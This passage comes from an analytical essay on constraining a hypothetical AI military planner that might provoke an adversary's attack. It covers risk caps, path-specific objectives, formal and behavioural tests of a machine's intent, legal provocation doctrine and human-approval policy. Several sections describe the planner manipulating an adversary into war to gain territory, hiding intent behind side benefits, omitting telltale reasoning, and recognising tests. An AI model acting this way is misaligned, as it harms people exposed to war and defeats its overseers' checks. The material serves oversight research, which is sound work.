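The officials also should not divide the rise in attack probability between the planner and the sentry. If the sentry took half the responsibility in the valley, a cap of 0.05 would permit moves that raise the attack probability by 0.10. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) looks for a fair way to share responsibility among agents, which may be useful when a court assigns blame.

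If both governments use AI planners, each may be able to show that it could not have avoided the war alone. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) calls this a responsibility gap. A cap still works here because it limits each planner's contribution, whether or not either could have prevented the war. It also applies before anyone knows whether an attack will follow. The two South Korean courts disagreed about whether North Korea's restraint should count in the defendants' favour, but a cap would have applied to the drone flights in the same way whatever North Korea did.

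### Removing the motive

A cap limits what the planner may do but doesn't remove its incentive to seek a war. The officials could also change how they score its plans, so that it gains nothing by getting the adversary to attack.

A causal influence diagram shows where such a motive comes from. It is a graph of a decision, the things that the decision affects, and the score that the decision-maker is trying to raise, with arrows from causes to effects. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces the first combination of Pearl's causal models with game theory to Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, whose diagrams covered several agents at once. The valley has at least these routes from the planner's decision to its score:

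- patrols → the adversary's decision to attack → war → score
- patrols → information about the post → score
- patrols → fuel and tired troops → score

The adversary's decision can appear as an ordinary event in this diagram if the adversary responds in a fixed way. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that once every agent in such a diagram has a strategy, the diagram becomes an ordinary network of probabilities. The assumption of a fixed response fails if the adversary learns about the planner's rules and changes its strategy, as when it uses a cap as a veto.

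*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines an instrumental control incentive as a reason to influence something because it affects the score. To test for one here, suppose the planner provokes the adversary but the probability of attack stays where it would have been if the planner had waited. The plan's value falls from 45 to 26, so the plan relies on making an attack more likely. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive is possible only if the diagram has a path from the decision to the score that passes through the thing being influenced. A path doesn't guarantee an incentive. If war were worth exactly as much as peace, the path would still exist, but the planner would gain nothing by making an attack more likely.

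#### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove the incentive by excluding the path's effects from the score. They choose the part of the world that the agent shouldn't use as a means to an end, and estimate how it would develop if the agent took a default action. They then score every possible action as if that part had developed in the default way, whatever the action would really do to it.

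Their simplest example is an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person standing beside a river blocks the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective is scored as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, the agent takes the short way. A military planner with this kind of objective could likewise respond to an attack that it had no motive to cause.

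In the valley, the officials would score every plan as if the attack probability stayed at 0.02. Waiting is still worth 31 but provoking is worth only 26, so the planner waits. This works even if the forecasts are poor and nobody knows how much the patrols raise the risk. If the attack probability under waiting were 0.10, the two scores would be 35 and 30, and waiting would still score 5 higher.

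*MONA* (2025) instead limits how far ahead an agent plans, by training it to consider only the current step and an overseer's approval of that step. It proves that such an agent has no incentive to control later states, whereas an ordinary agent does. A planner trained this way would have no motive to spend weeks wearing down a sentry unless the overseer approved of that, but it could still gain from a move that drew fire the same night.

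#### Side effects and proxies

Even without a motive to provoke an attack, a planner can raise the risk of one. Suppose the patrols also collect information worth 6. Their score rises from 26 to 32, one more than the score for waiting, so the planner sends them for the information. The real probability of attack then rises to 0.40.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method is safe only if the part of the world it protects is "stable", meaning that ordinary behaviour is unlikely to damage it. They compare such a system to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure but not when someone fumbles with it. A tired sentry with a loaded rifle is less stable, because ordinary behaviour could lead him to fire.

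They also tested the method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Three versions of the path-specific objective reduced the drift in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, but even random recommendations caused some.

The planner may also prepare badly for the attack it makes more likely. Suppose sandbags cost 2 and save 20 if the adversary attacks. They are worth having at an attack probability of 0.40 but not at 0.02, so a planner that uses the lower probability to decide on patrols and sandbags together will send the patrols without the sandbags. Farquhar and colleagues update the default at each new decision, so the planner would choose sandbags once tension had risen, if it still had time to fill them.

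Cutting one path may leave another with the same effect. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) warns that removing an incentive concerning one variable means little in practice if another variable can take its place. If the valley orders allow a first strike against an imminent attack, the planner could gain from the adversary's preparations even if no attack followed. The officials would have to cut that path too. But they couldn't cut every path through the adversary's decisions, because the planner would then get no credit for persuading the adversary to sign an agreement.

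### Using both limits

A path-specific objective and a cap fail on different moves. In this table, ignoring a letter costs the planner 1 and adds 0.04 to the attack probability:

| Move | Path-specific objective only | Cap of 0.05 only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols with no other use | Not chosen (26 against 31) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Patrols that also collect information worth 6 | Chosen (32 against 31) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
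| Ignoring a letter | Not chosen (30 against 31) | Chosen (32 against 31) | Allowed but not chosen |

The path-specific objective stops the planner from searching for ways to be attacked, including those that add too little risk to exceed the cap. The cap blocks useful moves that happen to be too dangerous. Using both also makes forecasting errors less harmful, because the planner has no incentive to look for patrol routes whose risk the forecast understates.

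Adding a war penalty to a path-specific objective would work less well, because the penalty wouldn't encourage the planner to deter attacks. Suppose sending reinforcements would lower the planner's score by 3 but cut the probability of attack from 0.30 to 0.10. If the score holds that probability fixed, the planner gets no credit for reducing it and never sends them. Someone else would have to be responsible for deterrence, and that person's reinforcements could provoke the adversary too.

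## Rules that turn on purpose: provokers in law and tests of a machine's intent

A cap on risk treats troops sent to deter an attack the same as troops sent to provoke one if both raise the probability of attack by the same amount. Officials who want to distinguish them could forbid the planner from making any move meant to provoke an attack, but someone would then have to establish the move's purpose. Criminal courts have long dealt with this problem, because people sometimes pick a fight in order to hurt the other person and then claim self-defence.

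### Provokers who claim self-defence

The Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have borrowed from, has a narrow rule on provocation. Paragraph (2)(b)(i), as reproduced in Open Casebook's *Model Penal Code section 3.04*, bars a person from using deadly force in self-defence after provoking the attack "in the same encounter" and "with the purpose of causing death or serious bodily injury". A man who insults a stranger to make him swing, intending to stab him when he does, loses the defence, but he keeps it if he only wanted to annoy the stranger.

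The valley planner might meet neither condition. Its goal was arguably land, with any deaths incidental. Its patrols also began weeks before the sentry fired, so a court might not count them as part of the same encounter.

The next paragraph of the Code applies regardless of purpose. It bars anyone from using deadly force if he knows he can avoid the need for it in complete safety by retreating, or by obeying a demand to stop something he has no duty to do. If the adversary used its unanswered letters to ask for an end to the night patrols, the planner could fail this test even if nobody knew why it sent the patrols. But the planner could get round this test, as it could Webster's, by keeping up the patrols until it is no longer safe to call them off.

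State laws have differed on when someone who provokes an attack loses the right to self-defence. Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, found that some statutes denied it to anyone who "provoked" an attack, without mentioning fault. Read literally, they would deny self-defence to a homeowner whose neighbour attacked her because he hated her choice of paint. Other states denied it only to the "initial aggressor". A person who started a fight could often regain the right by withdrawing and making that clear, but usually not if he had started it to get an excuse for using force.

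Verbal provocation is especially hard for such rules to handle. In *State v. Riley* (1999), the Washington Supreme Court held that a speaker does not lose the right to self-defence through words alone, because nobody may lawfully answer words with force. One judge disagreed with that reasoning and imagined a white supremacist who shouts slurs at the funeral of a Black civil rights leader, then shoots the mourners who rush at him. On the majority's view, the man could claim self-defence. A no-first-use rule with the same exemption would permit a provocation like Bismarck's telegram.

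#### Judging the earlier act separately

Robinson would let the provoker keep the defence and punish him for what he did earlier. His main example is a man who starts a forest fire to give himself a good reason to burn his enemy's farm as a firebreak. Once the fire threatens a town, somebody should burn the farm. If the law denied the man a defence, he would have less reason to save the town, and the farm's owner could lawfully stop him. The man would also be committing a crime, while a neighbour helping him burn the farm would be acting lawfully. Robinson would therefore treat the burning of the farm as justified but convict the man of intentionally causing it, because he planned it when he lit the first fire.

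This approach would suit soldiers because a patrol under fire could shoot back without first finding out why someone sent it there, and investigators could examine the planner's purpose afterwards. It also covers a schemer who gets others to do the burning, which matters when one side's planner relies on an ally.

Ferzan (2013), in *Provocateurs*, replies that starting a fire is a poor analogy for provoking a fight. Someone has to stop a fire no matter who lit it, but nobody has to kill a person they have just provoked. She finds it odd to call the killing justified and also hold the provoker guilty of murder because of it. In her view, the provocation changes what the two people may do to each other, so the later killing is itself wrong.

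Punishment after the event also has to be large enough to deter. The valley planner gains 14 more by provoking than by waiting, so the expected penalty must exceed 14. If investigators could prove the purpose half the time, the penalty would have to be above 28, and if they could prove it one time in ten, above 140. An AI system can't serve a prison sentence, so the officials would have to subtract the penalty from its score or punish the people who ran it, and by then their side might already hold the valley.

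#### Losing the right to self-defence

In Ferzan's account, a provoker loses the right to defend himself against an attack if he knowingly risked it without a good enough reason, even if he didn't want it to happen. The person he provoked still acts wrongly by attacking, and neither one's fault excuses the other's. Ferzan would not apply this rule to someone who provokes by accident, such as a speaker who doesn't know that a word is a slur.

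The requirement of a good enough reason protects people from threats. If a bully threatens to shoot a woman if she leaves her house, she may still go out and defend herself, even though she foresees the attack. The cap in the last section let the adversary block a road repair by threatening war over it. Ferzan's account would allow the repair, but someone would have to judge whether the reason for it was good enough.

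Ferzan's hardest case is the film *Death Wish*, in which a man walks through parks at night, posing as a victim, so that he can shoot the muggers who attack him. He could say that he only gave criminals an opportunity, and that killing an attacker in self-defence is lawful. Ferzan thinks he acts wrongly because he has made himself a vigilante and taken over a job that belongs to the state. This argument is weaker between governments, because she would allow more private justice where no working legal order exists, and there is no world police force to deal with an aggressor.

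Critics object that, on her account, a person can lose the right to self-defense through an insult but keep it after a punch. Someone who throws a punch may still defend himself if the victim pulls a gun, because a gun is out of proportion to a punch. But someone who mildly insults a listener, knowing that the listener may pull a gun, loses the right to resist the gun. The account also favors a provoker who underestimates the response, since he may fight back if he foresees a shove and meets a knife.

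An AI planner may leave better evidence of what it foresaw than most people do. If the valley system records a forecast of 0.40, officials don't have to guess whether it foresaw the risk. But they would need to require the forecast, because a planner that loses its rights only over risks it foresaw does better by not making forecasts.

Forfeiture also falls on the wrong people when applied to a whole country. The man in the bar loses his own right to fight back, but if the valley planner's side lost the right to self-defence, its soldiers and the villagers behind them would be exposed to an attack they had done nothing to provoke.

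### Police who create the danger they answer

American courts have faced a similar problem when police officers make a mistake, end up in danger and shoot someone. In the case behind the Supreme Court's *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017), two sheriff's deputies were looking for a wanted parolee in October 2010. Without a search warrant and without knocking, they opened the door of a backyard shack where Angel Mendez and Jennifer Garcia were napping. Mendez kept an air rifle for shooting rats and picked it up to move it as he rose. A deputy shouted "Gun!" and the two deputies fired 15 rounds. The shots severely injured both Mendez and Garcia, and Mendez lost much of one leg.

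The trial judge found that the deputies reasonably believed a man was pointing a rifle at them, but still held them liable for excessive force and awarded about $4 million. He applied a "provocation rule" that the Ninth Circuit, the regional appeals court, had developed. Under that rule, an otherwise reasonable shooting was unlawful if an officer had intentionally or recklessly provoked the confrontation through a separate violation of the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches and seizures.

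The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the rule, with one justice not taking part. Justice Alito wrote that courts must judge each search and each use of force separately, and that an unlawful entry couldn't turn a reasonable shooting into an unreasonable one. He also criticised the rule's two limits. The first required the violation to have "created a situation which led to" the shooting, which he thought too vague about cause. The second depended on what the officers intended, whereas courts normally ask what a reasonable officer would have done.

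But the justices left victims generally able to recover damages for injuries that an earlier violation proximately caused, meaning that the link was close and foreseeable enough to create legal liability. When the case went back in 2018, the Ninth Circuit held in *Mendez v. Conley* that the unlawful entry was the proximate cause of the shooting, so the couple could still recover. This is close to Robinson's solution, in which the shooting stays lawful but the officers are liable for their earlier conduct.

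That solution works only if the earlier act was itself unlawful. The deputies opened the shack without the warrant they needed, and the drones over Pyongyang entered another country's airspace. The valley planner's patrols and exercises stay on its own side of the line, so it may have committed no earlier violation. Officials who want to follow *Mendez* would have to make provocation an offence and again say how it differs from an ordinary patrol.

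#### Barnes v. Felix

In *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how far back a court should look. In April 2016, Roberto Felix, an officer patrolling a highway outside Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over unpaid tolls. When Barnes began to drive off, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and about two seconds later fired two shots inside, killing him.

The lower courts looked only at those two seconds. Under their "moment-of-threat" rule, a judge asked whether the officer was in danger when he fired and ignored how he got into that danger. Felix was in danger because he was clinging to a moving car, so he won. In May 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. Justice Kagan wrote that the inquiry "has no time limit", because earlier events can make an ambiguous gesture look threatening or harmless.

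A court may look at everything that led up to a shooting, but the justices expressly left open whether it counts against an officer that he created the danger himself. The lower courts had never considered that question, because they looked only at the two seconds before the shooting, which excluded Felix's jump.

The longer view did not help Barnes's family. In September 2025, the Fifth Circuit, the regional appeals court, found that Felix had acted reasonably (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Backs Officer in Deadly Force Case Using New Test*, 2025). The judges considered that Barnes had ignored commands and tried to flee onto a busy freeway, according to *Qualified Immunity, On Remand* (2025), a post on the law blog 600 Camp. Judge Higginbotham wrote the decision, although he had suggested before the Supreme Court's ruling that a longer view would make the shooting unreasonable.

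A review of the valley planner could go the same way. Officials who look only at the night of the shooting will see a sentry firing on a lawful patrol. If they include the preceding month, they will also see the patrols creeping closer and the letters piling up, but perhaps also aggressive behaviour by the adversary that seems to justify the patrols. Their rule also has to specify whether the planner's part in creating the danger counts against it.

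### Provocation between states

The Definition of Aggression, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1974 to guide the Security Council, contains the nearest thing governments have to a legal presumption against whoever struck first. Under Article 2, a state's first use of armed force in breach of the UN Charter is "prima facie evidence" of aggression, so it counts as aggression unless the Council decides otherwise in light of "other relevant circumstances", including that the act was too minor.

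The wording was a compromise between a test of timing and a test of purpose. The Soviet Union wanted the first use of force to be decisive. A rival draft from six states, including the United States, Britain and Japan, listed purposes such as taking territory or changing another country's government. Article 2 gives more weight to timing and treats purpose as one of the other circumstances that can be argued.

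In the valley, the presumption would favour the planner because the sentry fired first, and the sentry's government would have to justify the shot. It could point to the patrols, and the Council could excuse it for that reason or because one rifle shot is a minor matter. The planner's side still would not be the aggressor, because Article 1 defines aggression as a use of armed force, and a state that provokes an attack using only patrols and exercises on its own soil has not committed it.

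The European Union's inquiry into the 2008 war between Georgia and Russia, led by the Swiss diplomat Heidi Tagliavini, illustrates this. In September 2009 it reported that open hostilities began when Georgia shelled Tskhinvali, the main town of the breakaway region of South Ossetia, on the night of 7 August 2008. Georgia said it was responding to a Russian invasion, but the inquiry did not find enough evidence that a large Russian force had entered before the shelling.

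The report described years of provocation. Russia had given passports to much of South Ossetia's population and had trained and armed the region's forces, and South Ossetian militias had attacked Georgian villages in the days before the war. The mission used this history to explain the war and refused to place overall responsibility on one side, but it did not accept the history as a legal excuse for shelling the town.

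The mission did not think the provocations removed Russia's right to respond, either. It reasoned that if Georgian forces attacked Russian peacekeepers in South Ossetia, Russia could defend them with proportionate force. But it judged that much of what Russia did next, including its advance deep into Georgia, went far beyond that. So neither legal conclusion depended on whether Russia had hoped that Georgia would attack. A planner could draw the uncomfortable lesson that provocation may damage its side's reputation, but the side that gives in and fires first still breaks the law.

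### When a planner intends an attack

Courts infer a person's purpose from words and conduct. Researchers have tried to define an AI planner's intention precisely enough to calculate it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent that acts to bring about an outcome would have no reason to act if that outcome were going to happen anyway.

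Their first, rough definition compares the chosen action with an alternative. The agent intended an outcome if the alternative would be at least as good as the chosen action once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, so he intended to get the money. But he would still light it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

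Applying this to the valley means fixing the attack probability at 0.40 whatever the planner does. Holding back is then worth 0.40 × 80 + 0.60 × 30 = 50, and provoking is worth 45 because the patrols use fuel. The planner would therefore hold back if patrols didn't make an attack more likely, so their purpose was to provoke one.

A side benefit can hide this intent. If the patrols also collect information worth 6, provoking is worth 51, while holding back with the attack probability fixed is still worth only 50. The rough test therefore finds no intent to cause an attack. A planner could apparently pass the test by adding a modest intelligence-gathering task to every provocation.

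#### The exact definition

The paper's full definition closes this loophole. Ward and colleagues noticed that people often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help others, impress her friends and reduce her taxes, and keep her money if she could have only one of these. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that would make the alternative as good if all of them were guaranteed together. Everything in that set counts as intended. With the information worth 6, the sums are:

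| What holding back is guaranteed to bring | Value of holding back | Value of provoking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31 | 51 |
| The information only | 37 | 51 |
| The same chance of attack only | 50 | 51 |
| Both | 56 | 51 |

The two outcomes are enough only together, so the planner intended both to be attacked and to collect the information.

No side benefit is large enough to clear this planner. If the information were worth 100, provoking would be worth 145 and holding back with the information supplied would be worth 131, so the planner would still need the attack to make up the difference. The choice to provoke would stop depending on the attack only if the patrols reduced the total value by more than the 19 that the extra chance of war adds, and the information were valuable enough to justify them despite that.

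This definition may be broader than the ordinary idea of intention. A planner that would gain 100 from the information would send the patrols even if the sentry could never shoot. A court might say that it patrolled for information and merely welcomed the prospect of a war. The broader definition still seems better for a no-first-use rule, because a planner that welcomes an attack has no reason to choose the safest way of collecting the information.

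The rough test also works better when the night patrol is compared with a better alternative. Suppose a daytime patrol at a distance would cost the same 5 and collect the same information, but leave the attack probability at 0.02. The daytime patrol is worth 32 and the night patrol 51. If the attack probability is fixed at 0.40 for both, each is worth 51. The night patrol's advantage disappears, so even the rough test shows that the planner chose it because it made an attack more likely. Investigators should therefore compare a suspicious move with the safest way of getting the same side benefit, as well as with doing nothing.

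The full definition also handles chance. In the valley, the sentry might shoot 2% of the time even if the planner waits. Ward and colleagues would not count a shot as intended if it would have happened without the patrols, though in practice nobody could tell which shots those were.

#### Other definitions

Ward and colleagues built on *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018). Roughly, in that paper's account, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had the action not affected that outcome. In the valley this gives the same answers as the rough test. If the patrols had no effect on the sentry, the planner would still send them for information worth 6, but not for nothing.

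Their formal version has a flaw, according to Ward and colleagues. Suppose an app earns its best score when a user falls asleep with a video playing. The app can't put the user to sleep, but the formal version implies it intended the user to watch only in that case, because that was the best result available. The newer definition requires the agent to believe its action could make a difference.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also define a degree of blameworthiness, which doesn't depend on purpose. It starts, as a cap does, from how far the action raised the probability of harm above that of an alternative, here 0.38. They then reduce this if the alternative would have demanded a greater sacrifice, by the factor

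(N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

where N is a number that whoever assigns the blame must choose, larger than the cost of any available action. Waiting costs the planner no extra effort, so its blameworthiness stays at 0.38. If the only safer course had cost 50 more than the patrols, and N were 100, it would fall to 0.19. This could help officials to decide how severely to respond, but the choice of N is a judgment about how much sacrifice to expect.

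Hal Ashton's *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (2022) sets out what a legal definition of intent should cover. In Ward and colleagues' summary, an agent must foresee a result to intend it, but the result needn't be likely and the attempt needn't succeed. Under these criteria, a provocation can be intentional even if it adds only 0.02 to the probability of attack, or if the adversary ignores it, as happened with the drone flights over Pyongyang.

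Ashton also wanted to cover indirect intent. If someone blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on it, the passengers' deaths are an almost certain side effect, and the law may treat them as intended even if the bomber took no satisfaction in them. Ward and colleagues deliberately defined only direct intent.

Neither kind covers a planner that has nothing to gain from a war and sends the night patrols purely for information, knowing that they raise the attack probability to 0.40. The planner is not trying to cause the attack, and the attack is far from certain. A rule against purposeful provocation would therefore allow the same useful but dangerous patrols that a path-specific objective allows. Ferzan's standard would cover the planner, because she requires only that the provoker knowingly took an unjustified risk.

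### What officials can inspect

These definitions assume that someone knows how the planner values each outcome and what it predicts will happen. If the planner is a conventional program that scores its options, officials may be able to find both in its records and repeat the calculations above. They should also ask for the options it rejected, because a safer patrol that would have gathered the same information is strong evidence of intent only if the planner had considered it.

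A language model usually has no such table of values. It may rank a night patrol first without calculating anything, then produce figures to fit the ranking if an officer asks for them. Even a real table covers only what its designers chose to score.

#### Stated reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and officials can search it for signs of a plan to provoke an attack. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to get a user to say "banana", and added that the user would say it only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it needed "monkey" first, then steered the conversation accordingly. Officials could easily catch a military planning model that wrote out its plan this openly.

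Written reasoning is better evidence of guilt than of innocence. Like the notes on Yeo In-hyung's phone, a note about getting the sentry to shoot is hard to explain away. But a model can reach an answer for reasons it doesn't write down. If its developers penalised it in training whenever its notes mentioned drawing fire, it might learn to leave that out while still sending the patrols.

#### Altered scenarios

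Officials can also change the scenario and see whether the planner changes its plan. Ward and colleagues use this idea to define intention by behaviour, without needing access to the system's values. Under their definition, a system intended an outcome if it acts differently once that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this definition matches their main one if the system always makes the best choice, however its surroundings change, and departs from its usual alternative only for a definite gain.

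One of their examples is an agent trained on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the far right. It seemed to have learned to collect coins, but when experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so the coin had not been its goal. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did go for the coin. A military planner's purpose could be just as hard to identify if, in every exercise, the patrol that gathered the most information was also the one most likely to draw fire.

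Three changes to the valley scenario would help to separate the motives. In this table, the planner that wants only information values a war no more than peace, and the information is worth 6 to both planners that want it:

| Change to the scenario | Wants only an attack | Wants only information | Wants both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack probability is 0.40 whatever the planner does | Stops the night patrols | Continues | Continues |
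| A satellite already supplies the information | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| A daytime patrol would get the same information with less risk | Still patrols at night | Has no preference | Still patrols at night |

The first change alone would miss the planner with both motives, for the same reason the rough definition did, but the second and third would detect it. In the Pyongyang case, the weeks without balloons served as a natural version of the second test. The stated reason for the flights was gone, but the flights continued.

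These tests are easy to run on a machine. Officials can give a copy of the planner the same file fifty times, altering one fact in some of the runs, but they can't make a general relive the same week with one fact altered. If the planner chose the night patrol in 60% of runs with the original file and 20% with an altered one, about 25 runs of each would usually be enough to detect the difference.

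The result is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that the model had intended to teach him, since it stopped once he claimed to know. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. The model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm.

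The same thing could happen in the valley, because telling the planner that there is a 40% chance of attack whatever it does also tells it that the border is dangerous. An innocent planner might cancel its patrols to protect the soldiers, and officials would wrongly conclude that it had wanted an attack. They can reduce this problem by warning of the same danger in every version of the test and changing only whether the patrols affect that danger. The planner may also recognise that it is being tested and choose the daytime patrol for that reason.

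Ward and colleagues assume a system that makes consistently good choices from a model of cause and effect, and they concede that it is unclear how far language models fit this assumption. An erratic model may change its plan because of a change in wording unrelated to attacks. Running each version in several wordings would show how much of the difference between versions is noise.

The officials don't need the certainty that a criminal court requires, because cancelling a patrol is much less serious than sending someone to prison. If the planner keeps choosing the night patrol when a daytime one would gather the same information, the officials can send the daytime one instead.

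## Limiting what an attack permits, and other safeguards

The valley planner wants the sentry to shoot because, as it reads its orders, a shot entitles it to fight for the whole valley. Officials could remove that prize by changing the permitted response. Suppose the planner may use only the force needed to stop the attack and restore the earlier position. Its side then takes the first blow, fights for a few days and ends up where it began. If that is worth 25, against 30 for peace, the planner does better to wait:

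| Plan | Value if an attack permits a full war | Value if the response is capped |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 31 | 0.02 × 25 + 0.98 × 30 = 29.9 |
| Provoke | 45 | 0.40 × 25 + 0.60 × 30 − 5 = 23 |

The cap on the response works without any forecasts. Once being attacked is worth less to the planner than peace, making an attack more likely can only hurt the planner, no matter how much more likely it becomes. The cap also discourages some dual-purpose moves. If the night patrols collect information worth 6, provoking is worth 29, which is still less than waiting. The planner would send the patrols only if the information were worth more than 6.9.

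But the cap works only if the planner believes it will hold. In 1931 the Japanese army in Manchuria exceeded its government's limits almost daily. If the valley planner sees a one-in-three chance that its superiors will let a small fight grow into the full war, an attack is worth about 43 to it, and it again gains by provoking one.

Officials can make the cap more believable by writing down where the troops must stop, which weapons they may use and when the permission expires. They also need a rule for enemy fire during the response. Troops pushing an attacker back will come under fire again, and the planner could treat each new shot as a new attack that permits another response.

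### Necessity and proportionality

International law already limits what an attack permits. In its 1986 judgment in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that self-defence covers only measures that are proportional to an armed attack and necessary to respond to it. Lawyers disagree about how to measure proportion. Some compare the response with the scale of the attack. Roberto Ago, in a 1980 report for the UN's International Law Commission, compared the response with its aim of halting and repelling the attack, which may take more force than the attacker used.

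The valley planner would prefer Ago's reading, because it could argue that it must destroy every gun behind the ridge to stop the firing. Neither reading would let it keep the other half of the valley.

In 2003 the court applied the test to a naval clash from 1988. In April of that year a mine badly damaged an American frigate in the Persian Gulf but killed no one. The United States blamed Iran and attacked two Iranian oil installations, as part of an operation that also sank an Iranian frigate. The judges found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine suggestive but not conclusive, and thought the operation was out of proportion to the damage even if Iran was responsible.

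That ruling came fifteen years after the event, and a government that expects such a late judgment has little reason to hold back. Officials who write a planner's orders are in a better position than a court because they can set the limit before anyone shoots.

### The cost to deterrence

A cap on retaliation makes attacking safer for an adversary who knows about it. Suppose an enemy commander could seize a ridge worth 10 to his side, with a 30% chance of holding it. If failure means losing only 2, in casualties and equipment, the attempt is worth 0.30 × 10 − 0.70 × 2 = 1.6, so he attacks. If failure means a war in which he loses 40, the attempt is worth 0.30 × 10 − 0.70 × 40 = −25, so he does not attack.

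To deter him, the response has to make his loss from failure greater than about 4.3, but it doesn't have to benefit the planner. The planner's troops could destroy the guns that fired and the depot behind them, then return to their own posts. India's nuclear doctrine similarly threatens enormous harm to the attacker but offers India no gain from being attacked. In the valley, harming the adversary is harder to separate from benefiting the planner, because an adversary without artillery is easier to bargain with, and the planner may value that.

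The importance of weaker deterrence depends on how likely the planner was to provoke an attack without the cap. Suppose the cap tempts the adversary enough to raise the probability of attack under waiting from 0.02 to 0.05. The cap still cuts the risk from 0.40 to 0.05 if the planner would certainly have provoked an attack, but raises it from 0.02 to 0.05 if the planner would never have done so. The two effects balance when the chance of provocation without the cap is about 8%. A cap therefore makes good sense for an untested AI planner with a strong interest in the valley, and less sense for a cautious staff facing an aggressive neighbour.

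### A list of approved moves

The cap leaves the planner's methods alone. Officials can also limit those with a list of approved moves. Since patrols and exercises have to be on it, each entry should specify the form of the move:

| Move | Allowed without asking | Needs an official's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | By day, at the usual distance | At night, or any closer |
| Exercises | Out of earshot, with two weeks' notice | Artillery near the line |
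| Drone flights | Well inside its own side | Along or across the line |
| Letters received | A reply within two days | Delay or silence |
| Reinforcements | Replacing troops one for one | Any increase |

The planner can't avoid this list by finding a move nobody thought to ban, because any unlisted move goes to a person. The list has to include not replying as a move, or the planner could ignore letters without asking.

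Approved moves can still be dangerous in combination. Ten moves form 45 pairs, which a staff could review in a day, but they form more than 1,000 combinations in all, so officials will have to limit how many moves the planner makes at once. They should also expect the list of approved moves to leave out something useful. A list written in peacetime probably wouldn't have included the deal Kennedy offered Khrushchev in 1962, so the planner needs a quick way to ask permission for moves that aren't on it.

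### Human approval for moves short of force

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign against Iran, said humans would always make the final decisions on "what to shoot and what not to shoot, and when to shoot", according to Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* Most official policy also leaves these decisions to humans.

The main American text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not apply to unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons, so it would not cover an unarmed drone circling the sentry post or the software that proposed the flight. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an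 update of the directive within 90 days, to ensure that the AI systems the military adopts respect the chain of command. An AI planner that proposes a provocation and waits for a colonel's signature already meets that requirement.

A defence bill in the US Senate comes closer because it deals with planning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgment, though the bill doesn't explain what that involves. The wording might not cover a patrol meant to draw an attack, because the patrol is not itself an attack. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported in mid-November that Congress had not yet passed the bill and that its future was uncertain.

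On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military AI decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quoted him describing the agreement in two ways. He said that humans must take part in "any military decisions" an AI system makes, which would cover the valley patrols, but also that no "major military operation" may start without a human, which would not cover them. Bessent offered no text to show which description is correct.

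#### The nuclear commitments

Human control over nuclear weapons is the safeguard governments have been most willing to promise. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have all endorsed it in some form, as have India and Pakistan. The May 2026 US version keeps a human involved in both "informing" and carrying out the president's decision, so it may cover a system that reports an incoming strike.

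A 2024 Russian statement used the broadest wording, calling for human control over weapons and over "military equipment with AI technologies", which could include an unarmed drone. But Russia also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that the law doesn't define them. The objection is reasonable, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) found that states still lack a shared understanding of these terms.

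In a speech at the United Nations in October, India repeated its no-first-use policy, offered to turn it into a multilateral legal commitment, and said that humans should make the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). These positions do not address who decides where Indian troops go during a crisis.

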